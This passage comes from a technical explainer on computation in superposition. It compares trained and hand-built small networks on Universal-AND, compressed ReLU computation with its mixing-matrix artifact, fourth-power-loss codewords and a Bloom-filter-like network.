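The last row is the AND. Other combinations of the same four classes give other logical functions. For example, 20/3 × (B1 + B2 − 2C) gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on. The first layer therefore isn't specific to AND, and only the readout has to change to compute a different function.

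The combination also handles interference well. If the second input is off, its weight has no effect, so A has the same average output as B1, and C the same as B2, whatever the other inputs are. The readout subtracts B1 from A and B2 from C, so the average is zero. The same happens if the first input is off. Only random variation between the classes remains, and averaging over more neurons reduces it. With 1,000 neurons, class A has about 560 members and class C about 60, so each neuron in C needs about nine times as much readout weight for the classes to count equally. The trained readout does give the neurons in C larger weights.

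### The variance argument

Newgas gives an approximate argument that this dense circuit has a lower error than the sparse construction. Each input weight is u with probability p and l otherwise. The other active inputs add a random amount to each neuron, with variance about (u − l)² s p(1 − p). The ReLU multiplies this variance by a factor β, which Newgas assumes is the same constant for both circuits.

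In the sparse construction, u − l is 1, and the readout averages p²d neurons. Its variance is therefore

β s p(1 − p) / (p²d) = β s(1 − p) / (pd)

which is of order s/(dp) when p is small. In the dense circuit, the readout gives each class a total weight of about 4√s, where the √s makes up for interference blurring the differences between the classes. A class of n neurons then contributes 16s/n times the variance of a single neuron, and adding up the four classes gives

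16 β (u − l)² s² / (d p(1 − p))

In the dense circuit, p stays fixed as the network grows, so the variance is of order s²/d. Substituting p = log² m / √d into the sparse formula gives s/(√d log² m). The dense circuit therefore eventually has the lower variance if s grows more slowly than √d / log² m. Each of its neurons is noisier, but it averages over many more of them.

The experiment doesn't meet this condition. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, √d / log² m is about 1.5, and s is 3. The construction is meant to be sparse, but p is about 0.67, so each neuron would receive about two thirds of the inputs, nearly the same as the share of positive weights in the learned circuit. (With base-2 logarithms, p would be 1.4, which isn't a valid probability.) For 100 inputs, p falls to 0.1 only when the network has about 45,000 neurons, nine times the number of input pairs.

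Keeping the constants makes the argument look weaker. At the experiment's size, the formulas give a variance of about 0.0015β for the construction and 0.094β for the learned circuit, which is 64 times as high. The learned circuit would have the lower variance only above roughly 470,000 neurons. Taken at face value, the formulas predict that the construction should have won, though Newgas says the analysis relies on approximations without rigorous proof.

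### Why the construction fails at this size

The construction goes wrong because of the average effect of interference, which the variance formulas leave out. The table gives the calculated averages, ± one standard deviation, for three active inputs, 1,000 neurons and independent random weights.

| Input weights | Readout | Both on (target 1) | One on (target 0) | Neither on (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
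| 1 and 0, p = 0.67 | average of shared neurons | 1.67 ± 0.02 | 1.34 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
| 1 and 0, p = 0.67 | four classes | 1.00 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.24 | 0.00 ± 0.32 |
| 0.1 and −0.25, p = 0.75 | four classes | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.11 |

The published construction, in the top row, has a tiny spread, as the variance formula predicts, but its averages are far from the targets. Shifting and rescaling the output doesn't help much. If we set the average for "neither" to 0 and for "both" to 1, the average for "one" is 0.47. This is hardly better than the 0.5 that averaging the two inputs gives without any ReLU.

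The middle row keeps the construction's first layer and replaces only the readout, which removes the systematic error completely. So most of the difference between the two circuits at this size comes from how they combine the neurons, and little from density. The learned input weights then reduce the remaining spread by a factor of three to six. With the typical values, three positive weights and the bias add to 0.35, while a single negative weight cancels two positive ones and the bias, so a neuron is active only if its weights for all three active inputs are positive. This may be partly a coincidence, because Newgas chose the bias of 0.05 for illustration and doesn't explain why training settles on these particular weights.

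These figures are calculated from rounded weights, and no experiment has tested them. Newgas didn't build the published construction and measure its loss, so we can't compare its measured loss with the trained network's. The experiment does show that training finds a different solution, and the calculations give a good reason why.

When Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced the construction in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024), they wrote that real networks would probably need important changes to get a low error at finite size. They also warned that their solution might score badly on mean squared error, because they had designed it to keep every output within ε of its correct value. If all 4,950 outputs are off by 0.1, the total squared error is about 50. A network that always outputs zero misses all three true ANDs but has a total error of only 3.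 The weighted loss in the later experiment largely removes this conflict, since it gives the three true ANDs a third of the total weight.

### Weight decay and random weights

Newgas also suggests that weight decay favors dense circuits. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which pushes a network to use many small weights instead of a few large ones. For instance, splitting a readout weight of 1 evenly among 1,000 neurons reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.001.

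The best evidence for this comes from a network with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair its own. Training still produced the dense circuit, even though the one-neuron-per-pair solution has no error. Lower error therefore can't explain the result, but weight decay could. When the layers of both networks are scaled to minimize the weight-decay penalty, the dense circuit's total squared weight is about a third of the exact solution's. But Newgas doesn't report a run without weight decay, and gradient descent may just have trouble finding the exact solution. Weight decay also doesn't explain why the trained network differs from the published construction at 1,000 neurons, where the construction's weights are spread out too.

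A further experiment suggests that the first layer needs hardly any training. Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout. The readout followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Vaintrob and colleagues had suggested that a random layer might already compute every small logical function in a form that a linear readout can use, so that training would only have to find the readout. They planned to test this in the same way.

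Hänni and colleagues had proved a version of it. Alongside the sparse construction, their paper gives a dense one with normally distributed input weights and zero biases. To read off an AND, it adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. This is the same rule as A + C − B1 − B2. Two weights of the same sign add to a sum of larger magnitude, so when both inputs are on, these neurons have a higher average output after the ReLU than the opposite-sign neurons. When either input is off, the sign of its weight makes no difference, and the two groups cancel. The required width is again proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

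A comment on *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025), an earlier account of the same experiments, pointed out this overlap. So gradient descent arrived at something close to the published dense construction rather than the sparse one. Training seems to add the two fixed weight values, which improve the constant factor. One suggested reason is that normally distributed weights are often close to zero, and a neuron with such a weight does little to distinguish the classes. The two values may also be an effect of the clean setup, since they became less distinct when the number of active inputs varied during training. A network forced to use two weight values learned more slowly than one with an unrestricted weight matrix, even though it had far fewer free parameters.

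### How few neurons could be enough?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a stricter version of the task, in which the inputs and outputs must also share neurons, as they would between two layers inside a large network. The network computes only a given list of m′ ANDs instead of every AND. The paper proves that the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and gives an exact construction that uses on the order of √m′ · log m′. For a million ANDs, these are about 3,700 and 14,000 neurons before constant factors, so a better construction could improve the growth rate only slightly.

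The lower bound is another counting argument. Recording which pairs are on the list and the order of the answers takes about m′ log m′ bits. A network of n × n weight matrices with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold a number of bits proportional to n². The growth rate stays the same if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is less than half. By contrast, merely representing m′ features takes a number of neurons proportional to log m′.

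This limit doesn't apply to the networks that Newgas trained. They always compute the same full set of ANDs, so there is no list to record, and their readout layer is very large, with 200,000 weights even in the 20-neuron network. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the earlier sparse construction beats their lower bound for a similar reason, since its inputs and outputs don't share neurons.

Adler and Shavit's construction treats inputs differently depending on how many ANDs they take part in. For inputs in few ANDs, it uses *output channels*, in which each AND gets its own random codeword and both of its inputs connect to exactly the neurons in that codeword. For inputs in many ANDs, they recommend *input channels*, in which each input has one codeword and the network reads an AND from the overlap of two codewords, as in the sparse construction. The threshold between the two is the fourth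 root of m′, which is about 8 for all pairs of 100 inputs. Each input in Universal-AND takes part in 99 ANDs, far above that threshold, so input channels are the recommended choice.

Bounds like these leave the constants open, but *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates them exactly for a related problem. Each of m features has a random vector, and one threshold unit per pair of features computes their AND from the sum of the k active features' vectors. If the threshold is halfway between the ideal scores for one and two active inputs, and k is very small compared with m, the sum needs 16k log m dimensions for the expected number of wrong outputs to vanish. Moving the threshold to its best position, closer to the score for two, reduces this to 4k log m. This helps because pairs with both inputs active are rare and seldom suffer extreme interference.

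If we instead require all outputs to be correct with probability close to 1, the two figures fall to 8k log m and 2k log m. The ANDs share features, so one unlucky draw can cause many errors at once, which raises the expected number of errors without making it much more likely that any occur. The same random vectors can therefore seem to need eight times as many dimensions, depending only on the threshold and how we count errors, so a hand-built network that seems to use too many dimensions may just have an untuned bias.

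### Codes in trained weights

Trained networks do contain output channels. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call the mechanism *feature channel coding*. They trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, with each input in exactly one AND. The two inputs of an AND had almost identical weights on the neurons that raise the output. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared only neurons 0 and 4, so turning both on gave a much weaker signal.

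The trained network only partly matched the theoretical construction, because it also had neurons that lower the output, which the construction lacks. These neurons often had a positive weight for one member of a pair and a negative weight for the other, so they lowered the output when only one member was on. Even so, Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct the whole formula from the codes in the first layer by matching each input with the one whose absolute weights were most similar, as long as the network had been trained on enough examples to learn the formula well.

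Adler and colleagues then tested how many codes fit into a network, using 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each. About half the neurons raise the output, and about half the weights on those neurons are positive. Each neuron in a codeword uses four positive weights, so with j neurons, ℓ inputs and k ANDs, each AND gets about jℓ/(16k) neurons on average. For 32 neurons and 32 ANDs this is 2, close to the number they counted in the trained weights. Errors began when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, and training did not produce another method to replace the codes.

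That point came when there were about as many ANDs as neurons, so these networks never really computed in superposition, as Adler and colleagues say. The networks' codes resemble the theoretical mechanism but don't show its efficiency, and Adler and colleagues didn't compare them with a hand-built network of the same size. The networks used overlapping codes even for eight ANDs in 16 neurons, which would have fit without any sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions have overlaps than don't, so gradient descent is more likely to find one that does. This could also explain the result in the network with 4,950 neurons, though weight decay is another possible explanation there.

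Training produced different circuits in the two sets of experiments, whose tasks differ in just the way that Adler and Shavit say should matter. With one AND per input, the members of each pair came to share a code, while with 99 ANDs per input, each input got its own pattern across all the neurons. Tasks without such pairs don't always lead to dense patterns, though. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on continuous inputs learned sparse binary codes resembling those of Hänni and colleagues.

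## Could a trained network's advantage come from the test rather than from a better method?

Sometimes a task contains something its designers didn't intend, which the trained network learns to use and the hand-built baseline doesn't. The trained network then wins for a reason unrelated to the skill the task was meant to measure. The best-documented case is in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), where a trained network of 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. It clearly beat the naive baseline, but its advantage depended on noise from an untrained part of the network.

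### 100 functions, 50 neurons

Braun and colleagues were developing a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and wanted to try it on a network with more mechanisms than neurons. Their network receives 100 features, each of which is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For every feature x, the network should output x + ReLU(x).

A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each feature its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from this space and add their results back into it, and the transpose of W_E converts the total into 100 outputs. Because the neurons add to the input instead of replacing it, the input also reaches the output directly, through a *residual connection*. That connection is supposed to supply the x, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x).

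The naive baseline gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, the output lacks ReLU(x). That costs nothing if x is negative, which happens half the time. If x is positive, the error is x, and the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. An ignored feature therefore costs 1/6 on average, and since half the features cost nothing, the baseline's loss is 1/12, or 0.0833 per feature. (All losses here are divided by the probability that a feature is active.)

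The trained network reached about 0.06, or 28 percent less. It also treated all 100 features nearly alike. For an input of 1, where the right answer is 2, it typically gave about 1.6. One would expect this if all the functions shared the neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it *compressed computation* instead and left the question open.

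### The unintended part of the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. (Stefan Heimersheim worked on both papers.) Write G for the transpose of W_E times W_E, and f(x) for what the neurons contribute to the 100 outputs. The network's output is then

Gx + f(x)

and subtracting this from the target leaves an error of

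x + ReLU(x) − Gx − f(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx − f(x), where M = I − G

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. So the neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, not ReLU(x). If the 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, G would equal I and M would be zero. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions their overlaps are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so every target contains a little of the other 99 inputs. Bhagat and colleagues call M the *mixing matrix*.

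Entries of 0.03 are small, but each active feature spills into 99 other targets. For an input of 1, the squares of those spills add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for the ReLU itself. Braun and colleagues had reason to think the entries harmless, because they had checked the noise in the outputs and found that most of it came from the neurons.

An example with two features and one neuron shows how noise in the target can help. The targets are ReLU(x₁) + m·x₂ and ReLU(x₂) + m·x₁, and only one feature is active at a time. The neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends r times the result to both outputs.

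- If the active feature has a positive value x, the targets are x and mx, while both outputs are rx. The best r is halfway between, (1 + m)/2, and leaves a squared error of (1 − m)²x²/2.
- If x is negative, the neuron is silent and misses the mx, for a squared error of m²x².

Averaged over x, the loss per feature is

[(1 − m)²/2 + m²] / 6

With m = 0, the loss is 0.0833, the same as the naive baseline's, so sharing the neuron gains nothing. The loss falls to 0.0556 at m = 1/3 and returns to 0.0833 at m = 2/3. The neuron can only send the same number to both outputs, so moderate mixing lowers the loss by making the two targets more alike, not by making the neuron better at computing two ReLUs.

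The same reasoning extends to 100 features through the *eigenvectors* of M, the directions that M only rescales, each by its own factor λ (the eigenvalue). On positive inputs the neurons have to reproduce I + M, which multiplies each eigenvector by 1 + λ. Fifty neurons can cover at most 50 directions. Without mixing, omitting any direction adds the same error, but with mixing the best choice is to cover the 50 with the largest λ. The others are smaller than they were without mixing, so omitting them adds less error.

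A rough calculation along these lines, which isn't in the paper, gives a lowest loss of about 0.063, reached when the entries of M have a typical size of 0.028. It assumes that the neurons respond only to positive inputs and can cover the best 50 directions perfectly, so the close match with 0.06 may be partly luck. Braun and colleagues chose a width of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, whereas small widths gave more interference and worse results. According to the calculation, mixing helps most near that width, and the advantage disappears at about 300 dimensions.

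### Taking the mixing away

The algebra proves that the mixing exists, but not that it produces the trained network's advantage. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M freely. They reproduced the original results with the M that comes from a random embedding. A random symmetric matrix of suitable size gave almost the same loss, so the embedding matters only because of the mixing it causes.

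With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs. As the typical size of M's entries increased from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell steadily until about 0.03 and then rose again, as in the two-feature example.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing only helps gradient descent find a clever solution that would also work on the clean task. They trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

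The weights support the same conclusion. The neurons' input and output weight vectors lie mostly in the span of M's top 50 eigenvectors. Multiplying the two weight matrices together, without the ReLU, gives a matrix that preserves roughly those 50 directions and strongly shrinks the rest.

Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs, without error bars. The evidence is better for the clean task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later removed the residual connection, and training with squared error again produced the naive solution in all ten of their runs, though a loss based on higher powers of the error did make the neurons share.

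### A weak baseline on dense inputs

Trained networks also beat the naive baseline when each feature is active at least 20 percent of the time, even without mixing. Like the baseline, they give about half the features a neuron each, but they do better because they output a small positive constant for the other features instead of zero.

If a feature is active with probability p, its ReLU averages p/4 over all inputs. Always guessing that constant lowers the error on an ignored feature from 1/6 to 1/6 − p/16, a reduction of 19 percent at p = 0.5 and less than half a percent at p = 0.01. The real networks have no biases, so they have to build the constant from the activity of other features, which adds noise. Bhagat and colleagues added the same trick to the naive baseline by hand, and the result matched or beat the trained networks on dense inputs.

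Braun and colleagues evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so their single curve below the baseline combined two kinds of network with different advantages. Bhagat and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by evaluating every network at every sparsity. Networks trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense ones, while networks trained on dense inputs had a constant loss per feature on sparse ones. This probably explains why the original solution had seemed so insensitive to sparsity.

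### Checks on a claimed margin

Before crediting a trained network's advantage to a better method, one should work out exactly what its trained weights have to produce, given what the fixed parts of the network contribute. Here, two lines of algebra show that the target is ReLU(x) + Mx, which also changes the baseline. Bhagat and colleagues note that the baseline loss of 0.0833 holds only for the clean task, without the Mx term, but they didn't work out the baseline for the mixed task. If the naive network can also adjust its output weights to the mixing, its loss is about 0.108, because its neurons can't correct any error when they output zero. The compressed-computation network therefore had a larger margin on the task it was trained on than anyone reported, but that margin measured how well it fitted ReLU(x) + Mx, not how well it did the clean task.

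The random-fact challenge is cleaner in this respect, since it has no residual connection that could alter the target.

The baseline should also be designed seriously, with clear limits on which parts of the network can be changed. Suppose we could rescale its residual connection separately for each feature. For the 50 ignored features, outputting 1.5x instead of x would leave an error of |x|/2, reducing the loss on each from 1/6 to 1/12. The baseline's loss on the clean task would drop to 0.0417, well below the trained network's 0.06, without extra neurons. This comparison would be unfair because the trained network had to keep its residual connection fixed, but it shows how much a margin can depend on which parts of the network can be changed.

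Weak baselines are common well beyond toy networks. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals that had each introduced a deep learning method. They asked a language model to write a reasonable baseline for each task, limited to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and no pretrained weights. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. This shows that authors and reviewers often accept baselines that are too easy to beat. It doesn't show that constructions beat training, because some of the baselines were themselves small neural networks and the language model often had access to the score it had to match.

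If something in the setup might be producing the trained network's advantage, the experimenter should remove it and change nothing else, or better still, vary it gradually. If Bhagat and colleagues had only compared the original M with zero, a sceptic could have blamed some other difference between the two settings. But the loss fell and then rose as they varied the size of M, which is hard to explain in any other way. Continuing the training on the task without the suspected source then shows whether that source was part of the solution or only helped training to find it.

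Shi and colleagues add that comparing losses also requires checking the mechanism. Loss alone doesn't show how many functions a network computes. If a network with no neurons output 1.5x for every feature, its loss on the clean task would be 0.0833, the same as that of a network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly.

### What the mixing matrix doesn't explain

Nobody has fully worked out how the trained weights use the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues noticed that the input weights were mostly non-negative, so they tried to derive a network from M by semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. They used the non-negative factor as the input weights and the other as the output weights.

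This construction beat the naive baseline over a range of mixing sizes, with a curve of roughly the same shape as the trained network's. But its loss was higher, the range was narrower, and its weights were less sparse. In the trained network, the product of the two weight matrices closely tracks the entries of M, with a constant added along the diagonal. The team could not say what determines the size of that constant. They also found that lowering the rank of M, the number of independent directions it acts on, raised the loss in some settings and lowered it in others.

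The trained network therefore still outperforms the best construction derived from M by an unexplained margin. Removing M eliminates the whole advantage over the naive baseline, so M is known to cause that advantage, but nobody can yet write down weights that use M as well as the trained ones do.

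## How much of a trained network's performance can a designed binary code recover?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection that had mixed the inputs in the compressed-computation network, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The network then learned to share its 50 neurons among all 100 features. Their best designed code has a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. Because the loss is the fourth power of the error, making all the trained network's errors about 3 percent larger would increase its loss by the same factor.

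The task is otherwise much the same. Each input is now active 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, so about two are active at once, and the target for each input x is just ReLU(x). The task also omits the original experiment's random embedding, but restoring it gave almost identical results.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

This network still finds the naive solution when trained on squared error. To see why the exponent matters, suppose that only one feature is active, with a positive value x, and that the network outputs s·x for it. The output is too small by (1 − s)x, and some of the signal leaks into the other 99 outputs.

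Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on that leak for any linear readout. With F features, d neurons and s = 1, the average squared leak into each other output, in units of x², is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 100 features and 50 neurons, this is 1/99, so the squares of the 99 leaks add up to at least x². Scaling the outputs by s multiplies that sum by s², but it also makes the correct output s·x instead of x. The total squared error is therefore at least ((1 − s)² + s²)x², which is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals x²/2. The naive baseline makes no error on half the features and misses all of x on the rest, so its average squared error is also x²/2, and no way of sharing neurons can beat it on inputs like these.

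A higher exponent distinguishes arrangements with the same squared error. The table gives the average error for x = 1, using the best s for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each neuron shared by two features | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Leak spread evenly over all other outputs | 0.5 | 0.0056 |

When two features share one neuron, the whole leak goes to a single wrong output. Spreading it over 99 outputs makes each leak small, and the fourth power of a small number is tiny. In the last row the best s is 0.82, and the trained network's outputs are about 0.81 times the correct value. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores inputs with several active features and assumes a perfectly even leak. For a network with 10 neurons, the same formula gives 0.52, but *How a 10-Neuron Network Serves 100 Features*,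 an undated write-up, measured 0.38.

For any exponent q, the error in the middle row is 2^(1 − q). It equals the naive baseline's 1/2 at q = 2 and is lower for every larger q. This fits the experiments, in which exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all led to sharing. To measure how evenly the error is distributed, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have the same error. The ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher exponents.

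The calculation predicts a tie under squared error, so it doesn't explain why training produced the naive solution every time. Inputs with several active features presumably break the tie. Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast between squared and fourth-power error in 400 small networks trained on another family of tasks. Under squared error, even the best linear readout of the trained neurons leaked 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum. Under fourth-power error, it leaked only 0.02 percent more than the minimum.

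Shi and colleagues point out that networks do share neurons under squared error when they only have to store features. A likely reason is the position of the ReLU. In the storage example with f₁ and f₂, the ReLU came last and could set a negative leak to zero. Here it comes before the readout, so nothing removes the leak from the outputs.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

Most of the trained network's input weights are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

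When one feature has the value 1, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34, and every other neuron receives about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. If two features are active, their codewords may overlap, but two random codewords of this size share only about 0.6 neurons on average, so most of a feature's neurons are usually free of interference.

The readout is close to a scaled *pseudoinverse* of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors, is 0.996. Because the codewords overlap little, the network reads each feature from almost the same neurons that the feature activates.

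The outputs shrink because of interference. An active feature leaks into the outputs of many inactive ones, and the network can reduce all these leaks at once by scaling down its outputs. This also makes the active feature's own output about a fifth too small.

To check whether the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values that one feature produces and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was always the largest. So the set of active neurons determines the feature, and their exact values matter little for identifying it. The test doesn't show whether the output has the right size, only which output is largest.

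A readout close to the pseudoinverse is only limited evidence for a special code. Borobia and colleagues prove that, for any given code, a pseudoinverse with suitably scaled outputs has the smallest possible squared leak, so any network that learned to limit the leak should end up near this pseudoinverse. Random codes also come within 0.05 percent of the theoretical minimum for squared leak.

The average leak can be at its minimum even when the code is useless. Suppose 100 features share 50 neurons in pairs, and the two features in each pair have exactly the same weights. Borobia and colleagues show that such a code reaches the minimum exactly, although no readout can tell which feature of a pair is active.

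The advantage of a trained code is clearer in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible for any linear rule to detect reliably. Under fourth-power error, this number rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in networks with 400 neurons. Over the same range, the trained codes' advantage over untrained ones fell from 42 percent to 18 percent. By this measure, random codes may therefore be a better substitute for trained ones in larger networks.

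### What each part of the network contributes

The simplified networks use a set of codewords and the three fitted numbers described earlier, two for the input weights and one for the readout. All the designed codes in the table use codewords of five neurons. The last column gives the uniform increase in error that would produce each loss.

| Input weights | Readout | Loss relative to trained network | Equivalent increase in error |
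|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.90 | 17% |
| Equal-load code, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.67 | 14% |
| Random code, overlaps reduced | pseudoinverse | 1.36 | 8% |
| Equal-load code, overlaps reduced | pseudoinverse | 1.12 | 3% |
| Trained network's codewords, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 | 3% |
| Trained network's codewords, every weight fitted | pseudoinverse | 1.05 | 1% |
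| Trained network's codewords, two values | trained | 1.06 | 1% |
| Taken from the trained network | pseudoinverse, swapped in afterwards | 1.15 | 4% |
| Trained together with a pseudoinverse readout | pseudoinverse | 1.05 | 1% |
| Fully trained | trained | 1.00 | 0% |

Even the worst code in the table does far better than the alternatives that don't use a code. The naive baseline's loss is 28 times the trained network's, or 26 times if the baseline guesses a constant for the features it ignores. A random network's loss is 56 times the trained network's.

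In the equal-load codes, every neuron belongs to exactly ten codewords. This alone reduces the loss from 1.90 to 1.67. Reducing the overlaps between codewords helps more. This is done by a search that attempts 800,000 swaps. In each attempt, it picks two features at random, picks one neuron from each feature's codeword, and swaps the two neurons. It keeps the swap unless the sum of the squared overlaps increases.

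An exchange never changes how many codewords a neuron belongs to, so in an equal-load code the search can't reduce the total overlap, only spread it across more pairs of features. Each neuron belongs to ten codewords, which form 45 pairs, so the 50 neurons produce 2,250 overlaps. Ideally, 2,250 of the 4,950 pairs of features would share one neuron each and the rest would share none. In a purely random code, about 350 pairs share two or more neurons. These pairs interfere most, and the fourth power in the loss makes the largest errors dominate.

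The best of the designed codes does slightly better than the trained network's own codewords, 1.12 against 1.13, when both use only three fitted numbers. The trained codewords therefore don't seem to be especially good, and the trained network's remaining advantage must come from its exact weights.

Fitting every input weight separately lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05. (The paper's text describes these as the trained network's own weights, but in the table those give 1.15 with a pseudoinverse readout, so the 1.05 must come from newly fitted weights.) Keeping the two input values and training the readout instead lowers the loss to 1.06. The two improvements, 0.08 and 0.07, add up to more than the whole gap of 0.13, so they must partly correct the same errors.

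The row with a loss of 1.15 keeps all of the trained input weights and replaces only the readout with a pseudoinverse, yet it does worse than the version with just two input values. A network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse readout reaches 1.05, so most of the increase in loss comes from separating input weights and a readout that had adapted to each other, rather than from a limitation of the pseudoinverse.

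### The uneven weights

The large input weights average 0.34 but vary between connections, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, with a correlation of about −0.82, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variance. It makes sense for these neurons to have less influence because they carry more interference.

An equal-load code, in which all neurons are equally busy, can test this explanation. In the trained network, the standard deviation of the large weights is about 17 percent of their mean. If load caused 67 percent of the variance, equalizing the load should reduce this figure to about 10 percent. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the individual weights of an equal-load code, the figure was still about 15 percent. So something else must also make uneven weights useful. The pattern of overlaps around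 each neuron is an obvious candidate, but nobody has tested it.

They don't report that network's loss, which would show whether a designed code with individually fitted weights can match the trained network. For now, the unexplained gap is 12 to 13 percent of the loss, or about 3 percent in the size of the errors. Fitting all the weights shrinks the gap further but doesn't explain it, because an optimiser finds the weights and nobody knows what they mean.

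The figure of 1.12 depends on the fitted numbers, the search over overlaps, and a choice among several codeword lengths. The general design had a precedent in the sparse construction for ANDs, but the details came from reverse-engineering the trained network.

The result may not extend to networks of other shapes. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, training again spread the error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether the network had learned codewords. The network with 10 neurons for 100 features had no sparse codewords, and each neuron had a noticeable weight on about 90 features on average. Fourth-power error thus encourages sharing, but how the neurons are shared seems to depend on how many there are.

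### A network that learned something like a Bloom filter

A *Bloom filter* is a compact way to record which items are on a list. Each item has a *hash*, a small set of positions in a row of bits. Adding an item sets all its positions to 1, and checking an item means testing whether all its positions are 1. An item on the list always passes. An item that isn't on the list can also pass if other items have set all its positions, and this error is called a false positive.

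Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network that seems to work in nearly this way. Its input is a sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, with each vector multiplied by a random positive number. It must divide its probability equally among these tokens and give none to the rest. So it has to identify the active tokens and ignore their sizes, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network must reproduce the sizes.

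The question came from language models, whose final vectors have far fewer dimensions than their vocabularies have tokens. This *softmax bottleneck* prevents them from producing some probability distributions. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities* proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. The proof finds a suitable vector by inverting a matrix that depends on the input, which Gibson thinks a trained network is unlikely to do. A Bloom filter gives the same kind of result more simply.

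Gibson's construction gives each token a random hash of fixed size. The token's vector has equal positive values at the hash positions and zeros elsewhere. Take six positions and five tokens, and suppose that the input is 1.5 times the vector for "cat" plus 2 times the vector for "dog". If "cat" uses positions 1 and 4 and "dog" uses 2 and 4, the sum is

(1.5, 2, 0, 3.5, 0, 0)

The hidden layer must turn every positive value into the same number. One neuron per position can do this by subtracting ReLU(x − 1) from x, which leaves 0 unchanged and reduces any value above 1 to exactly 1. The result is

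(1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

which marks every position used by at least one active token. The output layer then scores each token by how many of its positions are marked. Suppose that each marked position adds 5 to the score and that the network turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, which makes a token's probability proportional to e^score.

| Token | Hash | Marked positions | Score | Probability |
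|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 4 | 2 | 10 | 33% |
| dog | 2, 4 | 2 | 10 | 33% |
| owl | 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 33% |
| eel | 2, 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.2% |
| ant | 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.002% |

"Owl" is a false positive because "cat" and "dog" have marked both of its positions. This does limited damage, since the two correct tokens still share most of the probability equally. Overlap between the active tokens helps here, although in most forms of superposition, overlap between active features only causes interference. "Cat" and "dog" share position 4, so they mark three positions instead of four, and fewer other tokens can match by accident.

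### Accepting rare large errors

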